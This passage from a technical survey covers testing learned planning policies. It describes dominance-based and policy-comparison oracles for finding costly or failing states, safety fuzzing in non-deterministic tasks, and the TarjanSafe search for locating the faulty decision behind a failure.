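Estimating probabilities can also cause false alarms. Suppose the policy is optimal and fails in 10% of runs from a test state and from each of its harder versions. Thirty runs from a harder version have about a 4% chance of containing no failures, so about 20 of 500 harder versions will show no failures. The oracle will then report a bug unless the runs from the test state also happen to contain no failures. The close match between 631.6 and 650.1 doesn't rule out such errors, because those are only totals. Enişer leaves statistical confidence bounds to future work.

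The basic oracle avoids this problem because it compares single runs with the same seed. Another test combined the two methods by estimating probabilities only for pairs of states where the basic oracle had found a seed-bug. In LunarLander, 99% of the seed-bugs passed this check.

Gross and colleagues reused the method on a policy for Cart Pole, a game in which a moving cart balances a pole. They treated a state as easier if the pole leaned less, and found over 100 cases where the policy succeeded from the harder state and failed from the easier one. These bugs are genuine as long as some controller can balance the pole from the state with less lean, which is very likely at small angles. This is true even though less lean isn't always easier, since a pole already swinging back towards upright may overshoot. Cart Pole has no randomness after the start, and in a deterministic task the 2022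 definition counts every solvable state as a relaxation of every other state. The number of bugs doesn't indicate how reliable the policy is without the number of states tested.

### Calculating how much easier a state is

π-fuzz requires hand-written rules for each new game. Eisenhut and colleagues automated this step for classical planning in 2023. A planning task lists every action with its precondition and effect, so a program can work out which states are easier than others and by how much.

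They used dominance functions, which Torralba had developed in 2017 to speed up planning. A dominance function D assigns a number to each pair of states such that, whenever s is solvable,

$$D(s, t) \le h^*(s) - h^*(t).$$

If D(s, t) is 2, the cheapest plan from t costs at least 2 less than the cheapest plan from s. If it is 0, t is at least as easy as s. If it is −2, t may be harder, but by no more than 2. If it is minus infinity, the function gives no information about the pair.

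Suppose a robot must take two parcels from a depot to a shop. It can carry both at once, and each loading, unloading or driving action costs 1. In state s, the robot and both parcels are at the depot, and the policy loads both, drives to the shop and unloads both, at cost 5. State t is the same except that the second parcel is already at the shop. Any plan from s must load and unload that parcel, and removing these two actions gives a plan from t, so D(s, t) = 2. Since s is solvable at cost at most 5, t is solvable at cost at most 3. If the policy's run from t fails or costs more than 3, t is a bug.

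Knowing how much easier t is than s can confirm more bugs than knowing only that t is no harder. Suppose the policy's runs from s and t both cost 5. If t is easier by at least 2, some plan from t costs at most 3, so the policy has a bug at t with a gap of at least 2. Knowing only that t is no harder than s would not prove a bug here.

Negative values of D can also confirm a bug. Let state r be the same as s except that the robot is at the shop. The robot can return to the depot at cost 1, so D(s, r) = −1 and r has a plan of cost at most 6. A run from r that costs 7 or more proves a bug, even though r is harder than s.

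The negative result on separate bounds doesn't apply here, because the structure of the task also tells the tester that h*(t) is at least 2 less than h*(s). If the tester knew only that h*(s) is between 0 and 5 and that h*(t) is between 0 and 8, comparing these ranges couldn't lower the upper bound of 8 on h*(t). The known difference lowers it to 3.

### Computing a dominance function

A realistic task has far too many pairs of states to compare directly. Torralba's method therefore divides the state variables into groups and builds a small model, called a factor, for each group. In the parcel example, the robot's position and the position of each parcel could each form a factor. The program computes a separate function $D_i$ for each factor and adds up the results:

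$$D(s, t) = \sum_i D_i(s_i, t_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the part of s that belongs to factor i. For s and t in the example, the robot and the first parcel each contribute 0 and the second parcel contributes 2.

The computation for each factor extends an older one for simulation relations. A state t simulates s if each action available in s is also available in t and leads from t to a state that simulates the corresponding successor of s. To find all such pairs, a program first assumes that every state simulates every other, then repeatedly removes pairs for which some action has no counterpart, until nothing changes. The version for dominance functions works with numbers and lowers them until they are consistent with each other. It also allows t to use different actions from s, or fewer of them, because only the cost of reaching the goal matters.

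The program needs to do this only once per task, in time polynomial in the size of the factors. Comparing two states then takes just a few additions. Larger factors capture more of the interactions between variables but take longer to process, so Eisenhut and colleagues limited each factor to 10,000 transitions. Higher limits took more time and gave little or no additional information.

### Two ways to use dominance

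The state-morphing oracle follows the design of π-fuzz. Given a candidate t, it generates every state s that differs from t in one variable and keeps those for which D(s, t) is finite. Changing only one variable makes this more likely, because a value of minus infinity in any factor makes the whole sum minus infinity. The oracle then picks up to ten of these states at random and runs the policy from each. Writing $c^\pi(s)$ for the cost of the policy's run from s, it reports t as a bug if the run from s reaches the goal and

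$$c^\pi(s) - c^\pi(t) < D(s, t).$$

The altered state s doesn't have to be reachable from the initial state, because it serves only as evidence about t. To save time, the oracle stops a run from s once its cost is too high to prove anything. If the policy's run from t costs 5 and D(s, t) is 2, only a run from s that costs less than 7 can prove anything.

This oracle often has to run the policy from states that it will never use again. The bound-maintenance oracle makes better use of each run by storing an upper bound u(s) on h*(s) for every state it has met. When the policy reaches the goal from a state, the cost of the run becomes that state's first bound. The oracle then compares the state with all those it processed earlier and updates the bounds:

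$$u(t) \leftarrow \min\big(u(t),\ u(s) - D(s, t)\big).$$

If u(t) is lower than the cost of the policy's run from t, this proves that t is a bug. The oracle compares each pair of states in both directions, so testing a new candidate can also show that an earlier, undecided candidate is a bug.

A state's bound also gives a bound for the state before it on a run. If an action of cost 1 leads from one state to another with a bound of 3, the first state has a bound of 4. The oracle processes every state on the policy's run from a candidate, starting at the end. If it finds that any state on the run is a bug, the candidate is a bug too, because the policy could have continued from that state at lower cost.

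The oracle can also use bounds from sources other than the policy. Eisenhut and colleagues added a short search, guided by hFF, that compares up to 10, 100 or 1,000 states with the stored ones. The search can help without reaching the goal, by finding a state that already has a good bound or is linked by dominance to one that does.

The strongest combination tested first runs the bound-maintenance oracle with 100 search steps. If that doesn't confirm the candidate as a bug, Aras and enforced hill climbing together look for a better plan. The oracle stores any improved bound they find and passes it on to other states, so one compute-heavy search can confirm several bugs.

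### Results against search

Eisenhut and colleagues tested these oracles in the same experiment as the planners and Lookahead. The four hours allowed per instance included the time to compute the dominance function. The table gives the percentage of candidates each oracle confirmed as bugs in six of the domains. It also includes a plain search and the combination of Aras and hill climbing for comparison.

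| Domain | State morphing | Bounds, no search | Bounds, 1,000 search steps | Search alone, 1,000 steps | Aras with hill climbing | Bounds (100 steps), Aras and hill climbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floortile | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Gripper | 11.0 | 32.9 | 84.0 | 64.0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Matching Blocksworld | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| Satellite | 42.7 | 52.7 | 53.1 | 43.9 | 54.5 | 58.1 |
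| Storage | 10.8 | 3.8 | 25.5 | 25.0 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| Transport | 25.0 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 20.1 | 35.3 | 35.4 |

State morphing works, but ten comparisons per candidate are often too few. ASNets run too slowly to make more comparisons practical. The group expects the method to do better with faster policies but hasn't tested this.

Maintaining bounds without search did nearly as well as Aras with hill climbing in Satellite, but found almost no bugs in Floortile and none in Matching Blocksworld. Adding search usually helped, and each made the other more effective. In Gripper, a search of 1,000 steps confirmed 64.0% of the candidates by itself, while a search of 100 steps combined with bounds confirmed 84.0%.

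The strongest combination matched or beat every other oracle in eight of the nine domains. The exception was Blocksworld, where it confirmed 34.7% of the candidates and Lookahead confirmed 59.7%. Its gain over Aras and hill climbing alone was usually small. The gain was 12.5 percentage points in VisitAll and about six in Blocksworld, but at most 3.6 in the other seven domains. In most domains, dominance therefore adds only a modest number of bugs for someone who can wait four hours and already has a good search-based oracle.

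The benefit in speed is clearer. In Gripper, Satellite and VisitAll, the bound-maintenance oracle with 1,000 search steps found more bugs within the four hours than any other oracle except the strongest combination. In each of the other six domains, a search-based oracle eventually found clearly more bugs, but in Blocksworld, Scanalyzer and Transport it took over half an hour to catch up. This speed is useful for a developer who wants to start working on the first bugs quickly.

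### Comparing a policy with its relatives

Instead of running one policy from two states, a tester can run two policies from the same state. If another policy π′ reaches the goal at lower cost than the policy π under test, then

$$h^*(s) \le c^{\pi'}(s) < c^{\pi}(s),$$

so s is a bug in π. This also covers failures, which have infinite cost. The comparison doesn't need a dominance function, and the run of π′ is itself the better plan.

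Sievers and colleagues built their 2026 policy comparison oracles on this idea. The alternative policies need no extra training, because training a network already produces many intermediate versions, which developers usually discard. Sievers and colleagues used ASNets from the 2025 work on policy selection by Eisenhut and colleagues. They tested the version that had performed best on separate validation tasks. For comparison, they chose 20 others from a set of 240 policies, ranked mainly by how many validation tasks they solved.

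Before testing for bugs, they checked whether the networks differ enough for comparing them to be useful. In the Childsnack domain, the policy under test solved 42 of 60 instances from their initial states, while ten policies together solved 53. In Floortile, the number rose from 22 to 33 of 60. In Ferry, the policy under test already solved all 63. Plan costs improved less, with the largest reduction in average cost in Satellite, from 58.6 to 54.2 on the tasks solved in every configuration.

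Running all 20 policies from every candidate would take too long, so the basic oracle runs at most five. It chooses those with the highest success rate so far (the share of their runs that revealed a bug). Every policy starts with a rate of 100%, so the oracle tends to try each one early. It stops a run when the run's cost reaches that of the policy under test, and moves on to the next candidate once it has confirmed a bug.

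### Combining parts of different runs

A policy can reveal a bug in another policy even if it never reaches the goal itself. Suppose the tested policy drives from one city to another through a small town but takes a long detour to get there. A second policy drives straight to the town and then gets lost. Following the second policy to the town and the tested policy from there gives a better route than either policy alone.

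The extended oracle uses such combinations. It goes backwards through the states on the tested policy's run and, at each one, runs the comparison with a probability of 30%. Let an action of cost c lead from state $s_{j-1}$ to state $s_j$ on this run. If $s_j$ is a bug, then so is $s_{j-1}$, because

$$h^*(s_{j-1}) \le h^*(s_j) + c < c^{\pi}(s_j) + c = c^{\pi}(s_{j-1}).$$

Repeating this step shows that the candidate at the start of the run is also a bug. The oracle also stores upper bounds for every state on every run and passes them backwards. This lets it find combinations like the one through the small town.

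Sievers and colleagues compared this oracle with the strongest combination from 2023 ("Dominance and search" in the table), and then joined the two so that they share their bounds. They tested up to 100 candidates per instance with a limit of two hours. The table shows the percentage of candidates confirmed as bugs, split by whether the tested policy fails or reaches the goal from them.

| Domain | Failures: dominance and search | Failures: policy comparison | Failures: both | Cost: dominance and search | Cost: policy comparison | Cost: both |
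|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 48.1 | 35.4 | 75.0 | 33.4 | 68.5 | 77.4 |
| Childsnack | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 42.4 | 25.7 | 42.8 |
| Ferry | no failures | no failures | no failures | 7.0 | 16.2 | 17.6 |
| Floortile | 2.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 31.6 | 23.3 | 32.4 |
| Miconic | no failures | no failures | no failures | 51.9 | 61.2 | 63.2 |
| Rovers | 99.4 | 44.1 | 99.2 | 37.5 | 29.3 | 37.7 |
| Satellite | 96.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 47.0 | 36.1 | 50.9 |
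| Sokoban | 73.2 | 6.1 | 73.2 | 28.5 | 5.3 | 28.5 |
| Spanner | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 79.4 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Transport | 98.6 | 95.7 | 99.3 | 36.9 | 47.1 | 56.3 |

Neither method is better overall. Policy comparison confirmed more failures in four of eight domains and more cost bugs in four of ten. In Blocksworld, the two methods confirmed 48.1% and 35.4% of the failures separately and 75.0% together, so they found largely different bugs. In Childsnack, Rovers and Sokoban, adding policy comparison to the older combination made little or no difference.

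Even the basic oracle, which only compares complete runs, confirmed 65.3% of the Blocksworld candidates from which the tested policy reaches the goal. In each confirmed state, at least one of the few alternatives it tried found a lower-cost plan, although validation had ranked the tested policy best. The extended oracle raised this share only to 68.5%, but in Transport it raised the share of failures confirmed from 85.5% to 95.7%.

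(Spanner had no bugs in the 2022 experiment but has many here. The later experiment used a different policy and tasks from the 2023 planning competition, where a policy can evidently reach the goal at more than the lowest cost, perhaps by picking up more spanners than it needs.)

### When both sides make the same mistake

Comparing two runs can't reveal a flaw that affects both equally. In the parcel example, suppose the policy wastes two actions from s and two from t, so that its runs cost 7 and 5. The difference is exactly what dominance predicts, and the comparison finds nothing wrong. In general, if a comparison of two finite runs proves that t is a bug, then

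$$c^\pi(s) - h^*(s) < c^\pi(t) - h^*(t).$$

The policy must therefore waste more from t than from s. A policy that fails from every state would pass all such comparisons, because a run provides a bound only if it reaches the goal. The bound-maintenance oracle avoids this limitation only when it gets additional bounds from search.

Policy comparison has the same weakness if all the alternatives fail in the same way, which is a real risk when they share an architecture and training process. In Sokoban, the tested policy solved 7 of 43 instances, and ten policies together solved 8. Policy comparison confirmed 6.1% of the 3,076 failures as bugs, while dominance and search confirmed 73.2%. At least two-thirds of the failures were therefore avoidable but not revealed by any policy the oracle tried. Policies with a different architecture or training might do better, and the method would allow them,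 but Sievers and colleagues didn't test any.

Dominance also provides little information in some domains. In the 2026 study, comparing states without search confirmed 55.4% of the cost candidates in Spanner and 46.8% in Miconic, but just 0.3% in Blocksworld and Ferry. Blocksworld may be difficult because the factors depend heavily on each other. Whether it helps to have a particular block on the table depends on which blocks are on top of it and where they need to go, so comparing small groups of variables can rarely guarantee that one state is easier than another.

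Computing the dominance function can also take too much memory. The results from Sievers and colleagues exclude tasks for which this or other preparatory steps, such as setting up the ASNet, needed more than the 8 GiB available. A developer with a larger task may have to rely on policy comparison and search alone.

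## Searching for unsafe runs when action outcomes are uncertain

The tests for excess cost assume that every action has one outcome, so a policy has only one run from each state. In practice, an action can have several outcomes because a wheel can slip or brakes can fail. Jain and colleagues extended the approach to such tasks in their 2025 work on policy safety testing. They also changed the objective to testing whether any series of outcomes can lead the policy into a failure.

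### Several initial states, several outcomes

The setting is fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning. A FOND task can have many initial states. Applying action a in state s leads to one state from a set T(s, a) of possible successors. The policy doesn't control which one occurs, but the task is "fully observable" because the policy sees the new state before choosing its next action. The model specifies the possible outcomes but not their probabilities.

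Suppose the ring of six cells is icy around cell 3, so that a robot stepping into cell 3 either arrives there or slides into the pit. Policy A, which always moves +1, now has two runs from cell 2. One goes through cells 3, 4 and 5 to the goal, and the other ends in the pit after one step. If each of 20 steps has two possible outcomes, a policy can have about a million runs from one state.

Planners that try to reach a goal in FOND tasks usually assume fairness. Under fairness, as Schmalz and Jain (2026) define it in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, if a policy applies an action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome occurs infinitely often. A robot that keeps retrying a slippery step will therefore eventually succeed. Fairness doesn't help a policy avoid failure, because a single bad outcome is enough to cause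 one. Schmalz and Jain therefore treat outcomes as the moves of an opponent trying to force a failure.

### The safety objective

A run is unsafe if it enters a state that meets the failure condition. Jain and colleagues score a policy by its worst possible outcomes:

$$V^\pi(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ meets the failure condition} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise, if } s \text{ is a goal state} \\ \max_{s' \in T(s, \pi(s))} V^\pi(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

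A score of 1 is bad here, which reverses the 2022 convention for failure avoidance. A policy that cycles forever without meeting the failure condition scores 0. The best possible score from a state s, V*(s), is the minimum over all policies. The state s is a bug if the policy scores 1 from s and V*(s) is 0.

On the icy ring, policy A scores 1 from cells 1 and 2. Both are bugs, because the robot could step back to cell 0 without going near the ice. Cell 3 is not a bug, because policy A moves on from there without risk. The pit is not a bug either, because every policy scores 1 from there.

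### What changes from cost testing

An unsafe run proves that the policy scores 1 from every state on that run. A safe run no longer determines the score, because the same actions could have other outcomes that lead to an unsafe run. The fuzzer therefore searches for unsafe runs and uses the states on them as candidates.

Unlike the random walks used in cost testing, the new fuzzer lets the policy choose every action, so the policy can reach all of these candidates by itself.

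The test's objective is also narrower than the one used in training. Jain and colleagues have in mind policies that learned by trial and error, with a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for failing. Such training balances the two on average, while the test covers only safety in the worst case. An exact test for excess cost requires optimal planning, which is the task the policy was meant to learn. Deciding whether a safe policy exists may be easier.

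An objective based only on safety can also flag behaviour that nobody would want to change. A truck that never leaves the depot is perfectly safe, so a state can count as a bug even if every policy that reaches the goal must take some risk. Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, give the example of crossing a road when a meteorite might strike. They argue for removing every avoidable risk only when the user treats safety as a strict requirement, whatever the loss in performance.

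### How the fuzzer builds a run

The fuzzer starts from an initial state, chosen with equal probability for each, and extends the run as follows:

1. Let the policy choose an action in the current state, and list all possible outcomes.
2. If one of them meets the failure condition, add it to the run and stop. The run is unsafe.
3. Otherwise, estimate how far each outcome is from the failure condition. If one state is closer than all the others, stop looking ahead.
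4. If several states tie for closest, let the policy act in every state of the current layer, list the states one step further on, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for this new layer. Stop looking ahead at the depth limit, if there is one.
5. Move to one of the states found, and start again from step 1.

If the lookahead finds no more new states, the fuzzer abandons the run, because no state the policy can still reach meets the failure condition.

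The procedure resembles enforced hill climbing, except that it accepts any unique closest state, even one further from failure than the current state. It never goes back to try an outcome it passed over. The published pseudocode would run forever on a policy that moves back and forth between two cells, so a working program needs a limit on run length.

### Estimating the distance to failure

In these tasks, the failure condition combines linear constraints on numerical variables with "and" and "or". The estimate is zero if the state meets the condition. For a constraint $\sum_i w_i x_i \le b$ that the state s does not satisfy, it is the amount by which s misses the boundary:

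$$h(s) = \Big| \sum_i w_i\, s(x_i) - b \Big|$$

For parts joined by "and", the fuzzer adds up the estimates. For parts joined by "or", it takes the smallest.

For example, a truck drives along a line of positions. At each step, it changes its speed by at most one and then moves forward by its new speed. It fails if it reaches position 16, or if it is at position 10 or beyond with a speed of at least 5. The truck is at position 8 with speed 3, and the policy accelerates, which may or may not work.

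| State | Distance to "position ≥ 16" | Distance to "position ≥ 10 and speed ≥ 5" | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action: position 8, speed 3 | 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 |
| Acceleration works: position 12, speed 4 | 4 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Acceleration fails: position 11, speed 3 | 5 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |

The fuzzer continues from the state where the acceleration worked.

The estimate is quick to compute but ignores how the truck moves. Suppose that the only way to fail is to reach position 16. A truck at position 12 with speed 1 gets an estimate of 4, and one at position 8 with speed 5 gets 8. The first truck can stop at once, but the second can't stop in time, because even under full braking it moves to 12, then 15, and then reaches 17. The lookahead deepens only when estimates are tied, so it doesn't correct a wrong ranking when they differ.

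Heuristics such as hFF do take the actions into account, but Jain and colleagues couldn't use them because existing planning heuristics don't support Jani, the formal verification modelling language their models are written in. With Jani, they could reuse tasks and policies from earlier verification studies. According to Schmalz and Jain, translating Jani models into PDDL, the usual input language of planners, is an open research problem.

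### Greedy choice or weighted sampling

The fuzzer can choose its next state in two ways. The greedy version moves to the closest state in the last layer it examined. The sampling version picks from every state seen during the lookahead, choosing state s with probability proportional to $e^{-h(s)}$. In the truck example, the sampling version follows the successful acceleration with probability 0.73 and the failed one with probability 0.27.

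Sampling sometimes lets the fuzzer go against a misleading estimate, but how often depends on the units of the variables. The closer of two states is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen if their distances differ by 1, and about 22,000 times as likely if they differ by 10. In a task whose variables have wide ranges, sampling may behave almost like greedy choice.

### Thirteen domains

Jain and colleagues tested the fuzzer on 13 domains, which fall into three groups:

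- Five come from verification research: two variants of Blocksworld, two of the sliding-tile N-puzzle, and a version of the Beluga logistics problem that Jain, Cascioli and colleagues had introduced in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. The group reused existing neural policies for these.
- Four are new variants of a truck problem. The truck carries packages along a line in one or both directions, and must not drive past either end. It can load and unload only at speed 0, and depending on the variant, it may drop packages while moving or fail to change speed.
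- Four are control tasks with real-valued variables: Bouncing Ball, Follow Car, Cart Pole and Inverted Pendulum. Their actions have only one outcome each.

For the last two groups, Jain and colleagues trained several small neural networks per task and kept the best-performing unsafe one. The experiment therefore compares ways of finding unsafe runs in policies known to have them, and can't be used to estimate how often trained policies are unsafe.

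The experiments compared five configurations. Four used either greedy choice or sampling, with either a one-step or an unlimited lookahead. The fifth was a baseline that picks among the immediate outcomes with equal probability. Each configuration ran 1,000 times on every task.

On the control tasks, all five configurations behaved identically. Each action has one outcome, so every layer contains a single state, which is automatically the closest, and only the initial state varies between runs. In Blocksworld, no configuration found an unsafe run. In all seven remaining domains, the distance estimate clearly increased the number of unsafe runs found. The configurations with unlimited lookahead found the most and took by far the longest. Greedy choice and sampling differed mainly when the lookahead was limited to one step. Jain and colleagues attribute this to estimates becoming more accurate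 deeper in the search, which leaves fewer errors for randomness to correct.

The truck problem suggests why guidance matters so much. If a truck runs off the end of the line only when its brakes fail ten times in a row, and each attempt has two outcomes, a run that picks outcomes uniformly at random finds this failure with probability 1/1,024. A thousand such runs would all miss it more than a third of the time. Each failed attempt also leaves the truck closer to the end than a successful one would, so a greedy search guided by that distance goes straight to the end of the line.

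However, four of the seven domains are variants of this problem, and its failure condition suits the estimate well. The experiment also gave every configuration the same number of runs rather than the same amount of time, so it doesn't directly show whether unlimited lookahead finds more unsafe runs per hour than a quicker method repeated more often. The count of unsafe runs also doesn't measure how many different failures there are. With unlimited lookahead, the greedy version always takes the same path from a given initial state, so in a task with few initial states it will find the same runs repeatedly.

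The search was still fast. The chart of running times goes up to 2,500 seconds per 1,000 runs, or 2.5 seconds per run, whereas the 2022 cost fuzzer had five hours to collect up to 200 states. Some of this difference arises because the small networks used as policies here choose an action much faster than an ASNet.

### When the fuzzer finds nothing

The Blocksworld result could mean that the policies are safe, or that 1,000 runs per configuration were too few. If a policy is unsafe from 1% of the initial states, 1,000 random starts will almost certainly include some of them, but if it is unsafe from only one in 10,000, they will miss all of them about 90% of the time. Even from an unsafe start, the fuzzer can follow an action outcome early on that leads away from the failure, and never return to the one that leads to it.

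A failed search proves that the policy is safe from an initial state only if the first lookahead covers every state the policy can reach from there and none meets the failure condition. Proving this for all initial states is the task of formal verification.

Cascioli and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for Blocksworld. They trained tree ensembles, policies that add up the outputs of many decision trees, to imitate the neural policies of Jain and colleagues. In two tasks with eight blocks, the imitations were unsafe from 1.1% and 1.3% of the initial states, and the same fuzzer found unsafe runs. The fuzzer can therefore detect failures in this domain, which makes it somewhat more plausible that the neural policies were safe or nearly so and that the imitations introduced the errors.

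The same study also shows that a policy can still be unsafe from many initial states after fuzzing stops finding new errors. Cascioli and colleagues alternated between fuzzing and repairing a policy until they found no new errors to repair. In one version of the truck problem, the repaired policy was still unsafe from 29.3% of a separate set of initial states. When they added a verifier to the loop, it found unsafe runs that the fuzzer had missed, and further repairs reduced that share to 0%.

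In the other 18 tasks with results in their main table, the verifier did not change this share, and they conclude that fuzzing is typically enough. But in 12 of those 18, the verifier ran out of time or memory before it certified the final policy. In four of those 12, the loop had stopped finding new errors, but the policy was still unsafe from 0.3% to 21.1% of the separate initial states.

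## Finding the decision that made a failure unavoidable, and repairing the policy

A confirmed bug shows that the policy goes wrong somewhere on its run from that state, but to repair the policy, a developer needs to know where. On the ring, cells 1, 2 and 3 are all bugs in policy B, but its only mistake is the drop into the pit from cell 3. On longer runs, the bug and the mistake can be far apart. In an example from Jain and colleagues, a car accelerates towards a wall, and the state in which it turned a corner 27 steps earlier is also a bug.

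### Faults

Jain and colleagues call a state safe if some policy can avoid the failure condition from there whatever the outcomes of its actions, and unsafe otherwise. A state can be unsafe before a failure occurs, as when a car is moving too fast to brake in time but hasn't yet hit the wall. The policy's decision in state s, written (s, π(s)), is a fault if s is safe and at least one possible successor in T(s, π(s)) is unsafe.

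A decision can be a fault even if nothing bad follows. On the icy ring, policy A's step from cell 2 towards the ice is a fault, even on runs where the robot safely reaches cell 3.

One run can therefore contain several faults, as when a driver runs two red lights and meets another car only at the second. But if every action has only one possible outcome, an unsafe state leads only to other unsafe states, so a run that ends in failure contains at most one fault.

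### Why goal-reaching is harder

This definition works for safety, but there is no equally simple one for reaching the goal. Steinmetz and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using a task with two states, s₁ and s₂, besides the goal. From each, action b leads to the goal and action a leads to the other state. The policy chooses a in both, so it alternates between s₁ and s₂ forever.

Each choice is optimal by itself under the qualitative objective, as in policy C's loop between cells 4 and 5. Changing either decision would repair both states, so neither decision is at fault on its own.

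The example depends on a zero-cost cycle. If action a had a positive cost and the tester used the quantitative objective, choosing a would be suboptimal in both states, because going straight to the goal would cost less. The difficulty arises when some actions have zero cost or the objective ignores costs. Steinmetz and colleagues note that it also affects policies that should maximise the probability of reaching the goal.

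This problem does not arise under a safety objective, because a run that circles forever without failing is a success. Cascioli and colleagues conclude that, in tasks where every initial state is safe, a policy is safe if and only if it has no faults. Without faults, every run starts in a safe state and each decision leads only to safe states, so no run ever fails. A fault on one of the policy's runs makes the policy unsafe, because some outcome of that decision leads to a state from which no policy can rule out failure.

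Without that condition, a run may fail without containing a fault. In one version of the truck problem, the truck may slide past its packages on an icy road, and no policy can guarantee that it won't. A run that starts in such a state may never pass through a safe one, in which case no decision is to blame.

### Deciding whether a state is safe

To confirm that a state on an unsafe run is a bug, the tester only has to prove that the state is safe. To confirm a fault, the tester must also prove that one of the outcomes is unsafe, which means ruling out every alternative policy. Both questions come down to the best possible safety score V*. In failure and goal states, it has the same value as the policy's own score. In every other state, it satisfies

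$$V^*(s) = \min_a \max_{s' \in T(s,a)} V^*(s').$$

The maximum takes the worst outcome of each action, and the minimum picks the action whose worst outcome is best. A state is safe if its score is 0.

Value iteration, a standard method for solving such equations, starts with a score of 1 for failures and 0 for everything else, then recomputes all scores until none changes. For the truck that can fail only by reaching position 16, even braking at position 15 with speed 3 leads to position 17, so the first round gives this state a score of 1. The second round gives a score of 1 to position 12 with speed 4, and the third to position 8 with speed 5.

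Starting from 0 matters because the equation can have several solutions. Suppose the robot on the ring has no goal and only has to stay out of the pit. A score of 1 for every cell would satisfy the equation, since each cell's neighbours would also score 1, even though the robot can circle safely forever. These extra solutions come from cycles that add nothing to the score, like the one in Steinmetz and colleagues' example. Jain and colleagues prove that starting from 0 always leads to the right solution.

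### A search that looks for safe cycles

Value iteration needs the whole state space in memory. Jain and colleagues therefore developed TarjanSafe, a depth-first search that explores only what it needs to settle one state. It examines a state as follows:

1. If the state meets the failure condition or the search has already recorded it as unsafe, return "unsafe". If it is a goal state or the search has recorded it as safe, return "safe".
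2. Otherwise, try the applicable actions one by one, and examine each outcome of an action in the same way.
3. If an outcome is a state that the search is still examining, count it as safe for the time being.
4. If an outcome is unsafe, give up on the action and try the next. If all outcomes of an action are safe, return "safe" without trying any others.
5. If no action remains, record the state as unsafe.

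The third step lets the search treat a state as safe when it finds a cycle that avoids failure. Suppose the search starts in cell 2 of the ordinary ring and first tries the move to cell 3. There it tries the drop, which fails, and then the move back to cell 2. Because the search is still examining cell 2, this move completes a cycle that avoids the pit. The search then reports cell 2 as safe without examining cells 1, 4 or 5 or finding a way to the goal.

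The verdict on cell 3 is provisional because it relies on going back to cell 2, which could still turn out to be unsafe. The search must therefore detect when a verdict no longer depends on unfinished ones. It does this with Tarjan's 1972 algorithm, which finds groups of states that can all reach one another and gives the method its name. The search records a state as safe only if it entered a group at that state and has finished examining the group. The provisional assumptions are all optimistic, so a state with no safe action under them has none at all, and the search can record it as unsafe immediately.

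### Allowing only a few departures

A policy that avoids the failure may differ from the tested policy in almost every decision, in which case it is little help in repairing the tested policy. Jain and colleagues therefore also ask whether a state is r-safe, meaning that some policy avoids failure while departing from the tested policy at most r times on any run. If a bug is 1-safe, changing one decision per run is enough to avoid failure. The departures can occur anywhere along the run, whereas the Lookahead oracle changes only the first one or two actions.

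All three bugs in policy B are 1-safe. From cell 1, the robot can follow policy B to cell 3, move on to cell 4 instead of dropping, and follow policy B again to the goal.

One can compute r-safety with a similar equation that charges 1 for each departure and r + 1 for a failure:

$$J(s) = \min_a \Big( C(s,a) + \max_{s' \in T(s,a)} J(s') \Big),$$

where C(s, a) is 0 if a is the policy's own choice and 1 otherwise. Goal states have a value of 0. A state is r-safe exactly if J(s) is at most r. For policy B and r = 1, the pit has a value of 2 and cell 3 has a value of 1, because moving to cell 4 costs one departure and nothing afterwards. Cells 1 and 2 also have a value of 1.

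TarjanSafe handles this question by tracking a budget of departures from the policy. A limit on r reduces the number of alternatives but rules out some of the easiest proofs. In the example above, the search proved cell 2 safe by moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3. This cycle departs from policy B at every visit to cell 3, so it eventually exceeds any finite budget. With r = 1, the search has to reject the cycle and continue through cells 4 and 5 to the goal.

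Some bugs are not r-safe for any finite r. If the robot had no goal and had to circle the ring forever, avoiding failure would require departing from policy B in cell 3 on every lap. The repair would still change only one decision, but the definition counts every use of the changed decision. Jain and colleagues considered counting changed decisions over the whole policy instead, but found this too slow in preliminary tests.

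### Working backwards from the failure

The tester finds the faults on an unsafe run by checking which states are safe and whether the policy's decision in each safe state has an unsafe outcome. Jain and colleagues work backward from the end of the run and keep all verdicts as they move from one state to the next.

This order is efficient because it starts with the easiest cases. Close to the failure, the policy has few ways to avoid it, so a short search is usually enough to determine whether a state is safe. Searches from earlier states then soon reach states that have already been classified. Starting from the first state would require exploring everything between it and the failure at once. For the truck approaching position 16, the search would first show that position 15 with speed 3 is unsafe. It would then need to look only one step ahead from position 12 with speed 4, because braking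 leads to the state it has just classified and the other actions lead to failure.

If the same action can have different outcomes, the search can't stop at the first fault it finds. An earlier decision may also have risked failure but turned out well on this run, so the tester has to check the remaining states, including those that this run could have reached but didn't.

### How quickly it found faults

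Jain and colleagues tested TarjanSafe on states from the unsafe runs that their fuzzer found. They took up to 1,000 states per task and allowed 30 minutes and 12 GB of memory for each. They compared it with value iteration and two other general methods, LRTDP and LAO*, which compute values only for states relevant to the starting state.

Value iteration almost always ran out of memory. The other three algorithms classified nearly all states as safe or unsafe within a fraction of a second. TarjanSafe was the most effective overall at proving states safe and at proving them unsafe, although LRTDP did slightly better on the hardest proofs that a state is unsafe. TarjanSafe often succeeded by happening to find a cycle that avoids failure. Its speed therefore depends partly on the benchmarks, and may not carry over to tasks where the system can't wait or return to an earlier state.

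Restricting the search to one or two departures from the policy did not make it faster at confirming bugs, and a considerable share of the bugs were not 1-safe. But showing that a state is not 1-safe was almost always much quicker than showing that it is unsafe, because the search has far fewer alternatives to rule out. It is a weaker result, though, since departing from the policy two or more times might still avoid the failure.

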